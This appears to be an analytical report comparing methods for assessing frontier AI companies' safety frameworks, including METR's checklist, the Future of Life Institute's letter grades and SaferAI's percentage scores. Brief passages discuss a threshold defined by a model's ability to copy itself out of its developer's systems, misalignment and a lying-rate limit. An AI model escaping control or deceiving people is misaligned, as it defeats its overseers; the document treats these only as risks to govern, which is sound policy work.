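- state how much risk the developer will accept, in terms of likelihood and severity;
- define capability levels and quantify its risk thresholds;
- give detailed evaluation procedures;
- commit to particular mitigations in advance;
- choose mitigations that effectively address the risks;
- set up governance that ensures the company keeps its commitments;
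- include a way of updating the framework;
- make most evaluation results and methods public for models above the lowest risk level.

Several of these criteria, such as having a mechanism for updates, would fit on a checklist. Others call for judgement, and Titus offered some by discussing the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI under each heading. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as proposed "without applying them", which is a little unfair, although Titus awarded no grades and described no levels of quality.

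The article is strongest on whether mitigations would work. OpenAI's first framework defined one critical level of autonomy partly by a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems under current security. OpenAI promised to add enough mitigations to reduce the risk of such a model. Titus pointed out that a model at this level can, by definition, escape, which makes the other mitigations worthless. A safer rule would forbid training or keeping any model that came close. An element checklist would have recorded both the threshold and the mitigation as present without showing that they contradict each other.

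### The AI Safety Index

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks each reviewer to give every company one letter grade in each of six domains, including Safety Frameworks. This avoids much of the work of a detailed rubric. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies.

The institute's staff first gather evidence, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026 for this edition. They arrange it in a grading sheet under four indicators: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The indicators come from the nonprofit SaferAI, which also supplied some of the evidence but did not take part in the grading. The sheet shows matching passages from the EU Code of Practice and US state laws beside each company's entry. The institute includes these as context and lets the reviewers set their own standard.

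The panel has seven members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, a specialist in international governance. Not all of them grade every domain. Reviewers weigh the four indicators as they see fit and can add reasons for a grade. The institute then averages their grades for each company, counting an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7 and so on down to zero for an F. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader who sees a C cannot tell whether the reviewers all chose C or split between B and D.

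Each letter grade has a scale anchor, a description of what the grade means. A framework earns a B if it covers the key risks with defined thresholds and oversight and has only minor gaps. It earns a C if it outlines risks and mitigations but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, and a D if it is vague. A company with no credible framework gets an F. These standards are absolute, so a company doesn't get a higher grade because its rivals are worse.

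Five of the nine companies had published frameworks of their own.

| Company and main document graded | Grade | What reviewers credited | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | B- | The most detailed framework; a Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviews | Retreat from its commitment to pause unilaterally |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | C+ | Second-best grade, though the published summary singles out no strength | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group; requirements may change if competitors act differently |
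| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | C | Sound matching of security levels to threats | Unclear decision-making authority; no audit mechanism; earlier pause commitments gone |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | C- | Strong threat modelling | Weak on chemical and biological risks; undisclosed thresholds; no stated board power over deployment |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework of August 2025 | D | Some useful threat modelling and thresholds | No defined decision-maker, audit or oversight body |

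The xAI grade is already out of date, because the company's new framework took effect after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

Some of these reasons have little to do with the scale anchors. Reviewers were most troubled by companies weakening their promises to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". None of the anchors covers how stable a company's commitments are from one version to the next. Some reviewers may have marked Anthropic down for the retreat while others graded only the current text, so readers cannot tell from the published B- how much the retreat lowered the grade.

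The lowest grades depart more clearly from the anchors. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, although neither has published a framework and both seem to fit the anchor for F. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, received an F. A safety team is not part of a published framework, and crediting one here leaves xAI, which has published a framework, only a third of a grade above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

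The evidence from outside the frameworks also includes a survey that the institute sent to companies. Five of the nine replied, including all those in the table except xAI. The sheet on frameworks notes, for instance, that Google DeepMind's framework mentions no internal channel for reporting concerns but that the company described its whistleblowing policy in the survey. Such answers give reviewers a fairer picture of the company but make the grade harder to interpret as a judgement of the framework itself.

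The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that poor disclosure and poor practice can look the same from outside. A grade in this domain is best read as the opinion of a few well-informed people on how a company plans to manage severe risks, based mainly on its framework.

### The case for grading

Grading can distinguish frameworks that a checklist treats as equal. In December 2025, METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, including those of the five companies in the table. The Future of Life Institute's evidence, some of which concerns later versions, shows how board oversight differs among these five. At OpenAI, a board committee can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic needs explicit approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors'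 models pose most of the risk anyway. Meta's board provides oversight, but the framework does not specify whether it can stop a deployment. Google DeepMind names no board-level risk committee, and xAI's August 2025 framework identifies no oversight body.

Graders can also notice when an impressive feature has little practical effect. xAI was unusual in setting numerical thresholds, which reviewers wanted to see from everyone, yet it had the lowest grade of the five. It did not tie the thresholds to any particular threat scenario or specify which safeguards would follow if a model missed them. Because nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the result, reviewers judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

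Graders who compare successive versions of a framework are also less likely to give credit for a promise that the company has dropped. According to the Index, Google's first framework said the company "would" pause development or deployment in some circumstances, the second said a response "may involve" doing so, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. METR had marked a condition for halting development as present in version 3.0.

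The other main benefit is that a company can learn where to improve, almost entirely from the reasons given for its grade rather than the letter. Meta can act on the institute's advice to make its thresholds measurable and set up audits of the framework, but not on a "C-" alone. A company can also respond to published reasons. For example, the institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could reply that somebody accountable has to make the final decision, and that the board committee can already reverse it. Readers can judge that reply for themselves, which they could not do if the institute had published only a C+.

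## Methods that mix the two: percentage scores from many small criteria

An assessor can also list many small items, as in a checklist, and grade how fully a framework covers each one. SaferAI, the French nonprofit whose indicators the AI Safety Index uses, has developed a detailed method of this kind. Stelling and colleagues described it in a December 2025 paper, revised in March 2026. They score each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria and combine the results into an overall percentage.

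### How SaferAI builds a score

SaferAI's criteria adapt risk-management standards developed over decades in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, whereas METR started from what companies had already written. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and expect low scores because the field is young. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score.

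| Dimension | Number of criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Known risks, the search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | How much risk the company accepts, its thresholds, and its policy on halting |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Security, safeguards, and continued testing of both models and safeguards |
| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, advises, audits and oversees; staff culture; openness to outsiders |

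Each criterion lists a few things that a good framework would include. The scorer compares the framework with this list and chooses one of seven percentages, each with a description of what it means. Scores on the external audits criterion cover most of the scale.

| Score | Scale anchor, shortened | A framework with this score for external audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned | NVIDIA |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Microsoft notes the value of learning from outside reviews |
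| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details | Cohere uses outside security testers |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps | OpenAI has outsiders check security and attack its safeguards, but not audit its adherence |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps | Anthropic commits to a review about once a year, limited to procedure |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive | G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, commits to annual compliance audits and outside advice |
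| 100% | The highest possible standard | None |

The steps are smaller near the ends because Stelling and colleagues think that distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling passages. Wide steps in the middle may also reduce the trouble the GovAI paper predicted graders would have with grades C and D.

Wording that lets a company decide whether to act lowers its score. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework said that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, "will be updated" through further testing and new threat models. Version 3.0 said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google's score for monitoring its safeguards fell partly because of that change.

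A company can sometimes reach the same goal by two routes, and only the higher score counts. For security, it can define its measures publicly and show that they are sufficient, or it can have outsiders verify them. Amazon scored 90% for defining its measures and 50% for showing that they are sufficient, which gives a weighted average of 74%. It scored zero for outside verification, so the 74% counted. A company that kept its measures secret but submitted them to rigorous outside checks could score just as well. Allowing this is sensible because publishing security details can help attackers, but so far outside verification has not raised any of the twelve companies' scores for security or for safeguards against misuse.

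The aggregation rule, which combines the scores on separate criteria into one overall score, is a weighted average. Because the dimensions count equally but contain different numbers of criteria, a criterion in risk identification tends to count for more than one in governance. Explaining why the framework leaves out certain risks is worth 5% of the total, a policy on halting 3.25%, and external audits 2.5%. Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was, but it is hard to see why explaining an omission should count for more than a policy on halting.

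SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, as well as frameworks. The July 2025 edition, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), scored only frameworks, on 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. Companies also publish very different amounts, so scoring their papers and reports could favour the larger ones.

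The narrower scope excludes relevant practices that a company describes outside its framework. Anthropic described in 2022 how it had people attack its models to discover unforeseen harms, but its framework contains no such process, so it scored 0% for looking for unknown risks.

### From Amazon's halting clause to a number

Stelling and colleagues publish a written reason for every score, along with the passages they based it on. Their entry for Amazon's halting condition shows how they convert a few sentences into a percentage.

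A framework needs three things for a full score on this criterion. The company should commit to pausing development, deployment or both if it cannot show that its safeguards meet the required standard. It should explain how it would pause development before the risk became unacceptable, or at least have a credible plan for working this out. It should also explain how it would withdraw a model already in use.

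Amazon writes that once a model reaches a capability threshold, "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". The entry quotes this and three similar passages. All four are firmly worded, but none commits Amazon to halting development. Some rule out only public release, so the scorers could not tell whether Amazon might still use the model internally. None explains how Amazon would withdraw a model. The score was 25%. METR also found no commitment to halt development.

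The 25% then goes through three averages. The halting criterion makes up 20% of a group of criteria on thresholds and safeguards. That group makes up 65% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325

Amazon therefore gets about 0.8 percentage points of its overall 18% from its halting condition. A perfect halting policy would have added another 2.4 points, so a company with no halting condition would lose only about 3.2 points. For readers who care mainly about halting, the score on that criterion is more useful than the total.

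Amazon's 25% looks harsh beside xAI's 50%, because Amazon says it "will" act, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Stelling and colleagues themselves call xAI's commitment heavily hedged. They may have given xAI credit because shutting down a running system is a way of withdrawing it, which Amazon's passages don't cover. The percentage combines how much a commitment covers with how firm it is, so readers have to check the written reasons to separate the two.

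Amazon's score of 0% for evaluation frequency also does not fit the scale, which reserves 0% for frameworks that do not mention the matter. Amazon commits to evaluating models during training, before deployment and again before major updates, though it sets no fixed interval. By SaferAI's definitions, it should have received at least 10%. The difference would barely change Amazon's total, but it shows that seven written anchors do not determine every score.

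No company scored above 50% for halting. Four reached 50%, and three of them (Anthropic, Meta and xAI) have since replaced their frameworks. Anthropic and Meta would probably score lower on this criterion if SaferAI assessed their current frameworks, because both have weakened their wording on pauses.

### Presence, quality and the space between

Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation that they "Assess Presence of Commitments, Not Quality". In their example, a company that defines its capability thresholds well would score well for having them, even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company would also score well for promising outside audits, even if it then hired auditors with too little expertise or independence. To find these faults, an assessor would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

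Despite this limitation, SaferAI's method measures more than presence. A presence test has only two results, whereas a company can move from 10% to 75% on SaferAI's scale by describing the same practice more fully. Some criteria also require the company to justify its choices, for instance by showing that its security measures are sufficient and that its testers try as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as an attacker would. The scorer has to judge the company's argument, much as a grader would when assessing credibility under the GovAI rubric.

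For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 50% for proof of its security, a fairly generous judgement of the quality of its evidence. Amazon uses mathematical proofs to check that critical software, such as its encryption, behaves as designed, but it does not show that its security measures as a whole would keep attackers from the model weights. It received partial credit because the same technique could help to supply that evidence.

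The scale anchors cause the opposite problem, because their wording can make the scores sound like findings about what companies actually do. The 90% anchor, for example, includes the phrase "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature". But a framework contains only the company's own account of what it does or plans to do, and Stelling and colleagues take that account at face value. Their percentages measure how fully and firmly a company describes a practice and, on some criteria, how well it argues that the practice would work.

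### A ladder from mention to design

Assessors can give credit for four different things, which form a rough ladder. The table uses invented sentences about outside audits.

| Rung | Wording in the framework | What the assessor has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | "We recognise the value of outside audits." | That the topic appears |
| Specified | "An outside firm may audit our compliance every year, with access to all test results." | Who will do what, and when |
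| Firmly promised | "An outside firm will audit our compliance every year, with access to all test results." | That the company has left itself no easy way out |
| Well designed | The same sentence, where the auditors are competent, independent and free to publish | That the audit would uncover a serious breach |

Companies do not always meet the scale's levels in order. For example, "We will commission audits" is firm but has almost no detail. A sentence can also let a company avoid a commitment without using "may". In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could decline any protection that it considered too expensive.

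METR's definitions differ in how much they require. A mention can be enough for accountability, while a framework must specify the evaluation frequency and firmly commit to the halting conditions.

SaferAI gives the least credit for a mention and the most for a firm promise. It assesses the design of a company's measures only where the company has to justify them, and even then it judges the company's argument without testing the measures. Unlike with a checklist, a company can raise its score by replacing a vague sentence with a detailed one. However, a detailed plan full of "may" and a firm promise with little detail can receive the same percentage.

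The GovAI rubric assesses how well a framework is designed, especially through its criteria for credibility and robustness. Titus also assessed design in pointing out that OpenAI could not contain a model that was able to escape. The AI Safety Index is harder to place because its scale anchors mostly concern whether a company has specified its thresholds and oversight, but its reviewers can also consider whether the arrangements would work.

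Adherence has no place on the ladder, because a company can break even a well-designed promise.

### Three other scored lists

Three other projects turned lists of commitments or good practices into scores. They differ in how they give partial credit and what they measure. Their results are outdated because they predate most of the frameworks now in force.

The oldest of these methods dates from October 2023. On the 27th, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for AI developers, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. In a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the practices. A company received two points for meeting a practice, one for "maybe" meeting it and none for failing. They converted the total, out of 84, into a percentage and a letter grade. Anthropic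 came top with 82%, a B, and Meta came last with 48%, an F.

Partial credit for "maybe" is ambiguous. One scorer might give a point because a passage is too vague to interpret, and another because the company clearly follows half of the practice. SaferAI's middle anchors avoid this by describing how much of the criterion the company has covered, regardless of how confident the scorer is.

Many of the 2023 points required little more than a mention. All six companies got credit for conducting research to advance AI safety, a practice that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected the government had worded too loosely. The points also had equal weight, so missing a whole safety framework lowered a company's score only slightly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored about 75% before either had published one. Anthropic's 82% and the 34% that SaferAI later gave it come from different lists and scales,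 so the lower score is not evidence that its safety policies got worse.

In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) published its tracker of the Seoul commitments, which gives each company a verdict on each component and an overall letter grade. Ten of the sixteen companies it covered, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

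If ten companies fell short on some component, the other six had fulfilled them all, yet none of those six earned more than a B-. The letter grade must therefore measure more than whether the components are present. The Midas Project criticised even OpenAI and Microsoft for vague and incomplete risk thresholds, which suggests that it was grading how well companies had specified their commitments. The tracker's creator also considered whether companies had carried out their commitments, where there was evidence, and advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. A single letter that covers both the text and the company's conduct is hard to interpret. The component verdicts are more useful, because a company can point to the passage it thinks the assessor missed.

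The last of the three gives no partial credit on individual items. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight promises that companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards into 30 indicators. They gave each of sixteen companies a one or a zero on every indicator, based on what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company could still get partial credit for a promise by meeting some of its indicators. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was 53%.

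Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no scores to make each decision narrower and less subjective, though they acknowledge that this can discard useful information. They took the wording of the indicators directly from the promises, so scorers still have to judge how much evidence is enough to score a one on an indicator such as whether the company should "empower trust and safety teams". When scorers disagreed, Wang and colleagues wrote more specific criteria, which is much the same remedy as defining a stricter presence test.

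Their scores measure adherence, or at least the part that companies disclose, so they do not belong on the ladder. A company with a firm and detailed promise to protect its model weights would get credit only for published evidence that it kept the promise.

Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. The low average is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security, because a zero means only that the search found too little public evidence. A company may have good security and prefer not to describe it, and Wang and colleagues note that some of the signatories largely do not develop their own models.

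## Twelve frameworks assessed both ways

METR and SaferAI assessed the same twelve frameworks, METR with its checklist in December 2025 and SaferAI with percentage scores in the March 2026 revision of its paper. The second column of this table counts how many of the nine elements METR marked as present in each framework, a score METR does not give. The percentages come from Stelling and colleagues, who score each framework overall and on the four dimensions that make up the overall score.

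| Developer | METR elements, out of 9 | SaferAI overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
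| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Both assessors appear to have read the same texts, which a fair comparison requires. They used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. METR's March 2025 edition linked to a draft of xAI's framework that xAI later replaced, but by December METR was quoting the final text of August 2025, which SaferAI also scored. METR's quotation includes the words "that xAI may utilize", where the draft has "that could be used".

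Neither assessor gives version numbers for the other eight, but Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the assessment. The main doubt is about Meta's framework, because the Future of Life Institute lists a version 1.1 from July 2025 and neither METR nor SaferAI says which version it read, though both quote the same wording on thresholds.

Some of the results went out of date quickly. SaferAI's March revision still scored the older documents, even though xAI had replaced its August text on 31 December 2025 and Anthropic had released version 3 in February 2026.

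### How far the two orderings agree

The two methods rank the frameworks in much the same order. Their rank correlation is about 0.89, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

Most of that agreement comes from whether a framework contains all nine elements. If METR had reported only which six frameworks do, the correlation would still be about 0.85. SaferAI scores those six at 18% or higher and the other six at 18% or lower, so the checklist is good at separating full frameworks from thin ones.

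METR's checklist cannot distinguish between frameworks that contain all nine of its elements. Six developers score nine out of nine, but their SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%. Anthropic's SaferAI score is nearly twice Microsoft's, mostly because of governance and risk identification. For instance, SaferAI credits Anthropic for its Responsible Scaling Officer and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Microsoft publishes no account of how its models could lead to a catastrophe. Microsoft does better than Anthropic on some criteria, such as describing its security measures and naming the executives who are responsible for particular risks, but none of these differences affects either company's METR score.

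The two orderings differ most in the lower half. Magic has seven of METR's elements, xAI six and NVIDIA five, but SaferAI gives Magic 11% and the other two 16%. Magic scores no higher than 14% on any of SaferAI's dimensions. xAI gains from its risk modelling, because it sets out five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon and restricts its models from helping with them. METR has no separate element for risk modelling. NVIDIA scores well for safety drills and for building awareness of risk into its engineers' daily work. The nearest element on METR's list is accountability, which all twelve frameworks contain.

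Twelve cases are few, and some of METR's marks are debatable, but the correlation is not very sensitive to those marks. Removing Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's marks for halting development and xAI's mark for capability thresholds lowers it only to about 0.87.

The overlap between the lists is a more serious limit. Seven of METR's elements have close counterparts among SaferAI's criteria, and those counterparts carry about a fifth of SaferAI's total weight. The share rises to about three tenths if we include audits and board oversight, the nearest match for METR's accountability element. Some agreement was inevitable because both assessors asked similar questions about the same documents. A developer that writes a long and detailed framework will also tend to do well on almost any list. The correlation shows that the two methods measure something in common, but that could as easily be thorough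 writing as safety.

### Agreement on single elements

SaferAI's scores on individual criteria allow a closer comparison. For five of METR's elements, the table below gives the range of scores on the nearest SaferAI criterion or group of criteria.

| Element | SaferAI scores where METR found the element | SaferAI scores where METR did not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 25–50% | 10% |
| Capability elicitation | 25–90% | 0% |
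| Model weight security | 0–74% | 0% |
| Evaluation frequency | 0–100% | 0% |
| Conditions for halting development | 10–50% | 0–50% |

The assessors agree completely on which frameworks have at least some capability thresholds and some commitment to elicitation. The scores add detail that METR's marks leave out. On elicitation, Amazon scores 25% and OpenAI 90%, because OpenAI describes several ways to draw out a model's full abilities.

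METR and SaferAI disagree about xAI's coverage of model weight security. METR counts the element as present because xAI claims that its security would stop a motivated thief without state backing. SaferAI scores the element at 0% because xAI describes no security measures.

The disagreement over evaluation frequency is wider. METR credits OpenAI, Meta and Amazon with this element, but SaferAI scores them 0%. METR accepts a commitment to test at certain stages, such as before deployment, while SaferAI looks for tests at regular intervals of time or of growth in computing power. Naver ranks near the bottom of both lists overall but scores 90% here because it promises an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

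The two assessments agree least on halting, partly because SaferAI's criterion covers withdrawing a model from use as well as stopping its development. That helps explain how xAI could get 50% from SaferAI without METR's mark. It doesn't explain Google DeepMind's 10%, since METR credits Google with conditions for halting both development and deployment. SaferAI's low score fits the text of Google's framework better, because Google never promises to stop.

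### Capability thresholds in three frameworks

METR marks capability thresholds as present in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. SaferAI scores the three frameworks 50%, 25% and 25% for thresholds described in words, and 25%, 10% and 10% for thresholds with numbers. The threshold passages in the frameworks differ more than either set of figures suggests.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry applies to a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps the bar from rising each time a competitor releases a more helpful model. The Critical threshold covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole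 process without human intervention. The weak point of the High threshold is the word "meaningful", which OpenAI does not quantify. OpenAI is more specific about AI self-improvement, where one test is whether a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios", leading to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Stelling and colleagues point out that Google does not define severe harm. Google also has only one level for this risk, so the threshold does not distinguish a model that barely crosses it from one far beyond it.

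An earlier version of Google's framework was more specific than version 3.0. It referred to a "self-replicating CBRN agent" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), and for AI research it gave the example of doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". SaferAI lowered Google's score for these changes, but they did not affect METR's mark because the framework still describes levels of ability that require a response.

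xAI's mark is the hardest to justify. As evidence, METR quotes xAI's statement that its framework outlines "the quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". This announces thresholds without giving any. The thresholds that xAI (2025) does set concern how often its model answers restricted questions and how often it lies. The framework also names four tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, including a virology test and a set of hacking challenges, but it gives no score on any of them that would require stronger safeguards.

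In its draft, xAI (2025) gave only placeholders for its capability thresholds, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for the virology test, and said it would choose the real figures in a future version. Stelling and colleagues overstate what the draft contained when they write that it had specific thresholds, which the final version removed. They add that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Grok 4 may have exceeded a sample figure, but xAI had not yet adopted a threshold.

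The sample figures in xAI's draft were targets for a model with its safeguards in place. Capability thresholds in the usual sense, such as OpenAI's, determine when a model needs safeguards. The draft treats safeguards as adequate only if the model's score stays within the stated limits. Its sample limit for virology was 15%, although the best models of January 2025 already scored 35.4%, so xAI presumably meant to keep its model's score down through refusals and filters.

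xAI did keep one of the sample figures, the limit of 50% on lying in the honesty test MASK. For the dangerous-capability tests, it dropped the figures and wrote that it planned to add more thresholds. That is a real loss of detail, even though the old figures were never binding.

SaferAI also seems to have overlooked a safeguard threshold that xAI has. Stelling and colleagues find that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, and give a minimum refusal rate as an example of what they wanted. xAI scored 0% on that criterion, although its limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions amounts to a refusal rate above 95%. METR, by contrast, credits xAI with a capability threshold that it lacks.

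A measurable standard can still be a poor one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls both of xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety. The criticism is convincing for the honesty threshold, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass. How much the refusal threshold shows depends on how hard the questions are and whether the testers try to get round the safeguards.

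### Meta and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 matches SaferAI's scores more closely than the summer 2026 edition, which graded several newer frameworks. The December reviewers saw evidence up to 8 November 2025. The numbers in brackets are the averages of their grades, with an A worth 4.0.

| Developer | SaferAI overall | AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks grade |
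|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.65) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ (2.55) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ (2.45) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.62) |
| xAI | 16% | D+ (1.50) |

The assessments agree on the order of every pair except Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead, which is too small a gap to mean much. If Google had received Meta's 50% for its halting policy instead of 10%, its total would have risen by 1.3 points, probably enough to overtake Meta. The main disagreement is about the size of the gap, since SaferAI rates the two frameworks about equally and the Index puts Google ahead by most of a letter grade.

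Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader scope of other assessments, which also consider published research and reports on individual models. AI Lab Watch, one such assessment, gives Google 20% and Meta 5%. Scope also helps explain the Index's overall grades of C for Google and D for Meta, which cover matters such as lobbying and whistleblower protection.

But scope cannot fully explain why Google also did better on the framework grades. Reviewers based those grades mainly on the frameworks themselves, using SaferAI's four headings. They also had some outside evidence, since Google answered the institute's survey and Meta did not.

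Weighting probably accounts for much of the rest. SaferAI gives Google 43% and Meta 18% for covering the known types of risk, but gives Google 13% and Meta 41% for modelling how those risks could lead to harm. It weights the two criteria equally, so the companies' combined scores on them are nearly the same.

The Index's reviewers had no fixed weights. They praised Google for adding manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) to the risks it covers, and for testing early enough to leave a safety margin. They also liked Meta's risk modelling but criticised its narrow coverage and its unclear process for halting development. A reviewer who considers loss of control the most serious danger could reasonably mark Meta down heavily, because its framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

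The scales also differ, so 34% and a C+ can describe much the same framework. An average of 34% falls between SaferAI's anchors for a partly addressed criterion and a moderately addressed one. This is fairly close to the Index's summer 2026 description of a C, a framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance. The percentage looks much worse because many readers will read 34% as a failing exam mark.

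SaferAI's scoring method also keeps scores low because it averages in a zero for every missing practice, including practices that hardly any company has adopted. A reviewer assigning a single letter grade can give a company credit for a good framework overall without deducting marks for each omission.

### The peer ceiling

Low scores could mean that SaferAI asks for too much, so Stelling and colleagues tested whether companies could do better. They combined the highest score that any of the twelve frameworks achieved on each criterion, using the normal weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, is 54%, three times the median of 18%. The same exercise on METR's checklist would give nine out of nine, which half the companies have already reached.

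The ceiling is much higher for some dimensions than for others.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Most of the governance measures already exist at one company or another, but no company has all of them. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group, G42 has a risk committee of senior managers, and Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer. Banks and airlines have long had similar arrangements, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have been slow to adopt them. By contrast, they think the ceiling for risk analysis may be low because nobody yet has good methods for measuring these risks or deciding how much of them to accept.

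The 54% probably somewhat overestimates what companies have shown to be feasible. Taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select those where the scorer was generous. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores come from outside the five leading developers, and a company without a frontier model can easily promise a great deal. SaferAI's help in writing G42's framework may also bias the estimate, but only slightly, since leaving G42 out would lower the ceiling by about 1.5 points.

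In another respect, 54% understates what is possible, because it includes only what at least one company has already written. On nine criteria, worth about 13% of the total, no company scores above 10%. Some of these are hard to meet, such as stating the acceptable risk as a probability of a given amount of harm. Others require no new science, such as committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, on which all twelve companies scored zero. Another is consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept, on which the best score was 10%.

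## What each method rewards

If a developer has one more hour to work on its safety framework before an assessor reads it, the best use of that hour depends on how the assessment method awards credit.

An element checklist gives full credit for the first adequate passage on a subject and none for anything the developer adds to it. On SaferAI's graded scale, a bare mention earns 10 percentage points on a criterion, and the next five steps add 15, 25, 25, 15 and 10. The largest gains come from turning a partly addressed criterion into a well addressed one, usually by adding detail, replacing "may" with "will" and giving reasons.

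Amazon wrote nearly three pages about protecting model weights and named its encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR gave both companies the same mark, but Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% and xAI 0%. Most of that gap seems fair, although naming a common encryption standard does little to show that an employee could not copy the weights.

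The same scoring schedules determine how much credit a company loses when it deletes detail. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in governance, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". METR still found the accountability element in version 3.0, while SaferAI lowered Google's score on the advice and challenge criterion.

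### Breadth and depth

This example uses three invented frameworks and ten equally weighted criteria, each on a different subject. The first framework mentions all ten subjects but develops none. The second covers two moderately well and omits the rest. The third covers all ten moderately well.

| Framework | Checklist | Average on SaferAI's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ten criteria at 10% | 10 of 10 | 10% |
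| Two criteria at 50%, eight at 0% | 2 of 10 | 10% |
| Ten criteria at 50% | 10 of 10 | 50% |

The checklist measures only breadth, so it gives the first and third frameworks the same score. Six real frameworks tied at nine out of nine for the same reason. The average separates the first framework from the third, but it counts five bare mentions the same as one moderately developed commitment, so the first and second frameworks tie.

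Which of those two is better depends on what the second one covers. If its two subjects are a capability threshold for biological weapons and a halting condition tied to it, the company has the start of a working rule, but if they are staff training and public reporting, it has no rule for dangerous models. Readers can learn which subjects it covers only from the separate scores.

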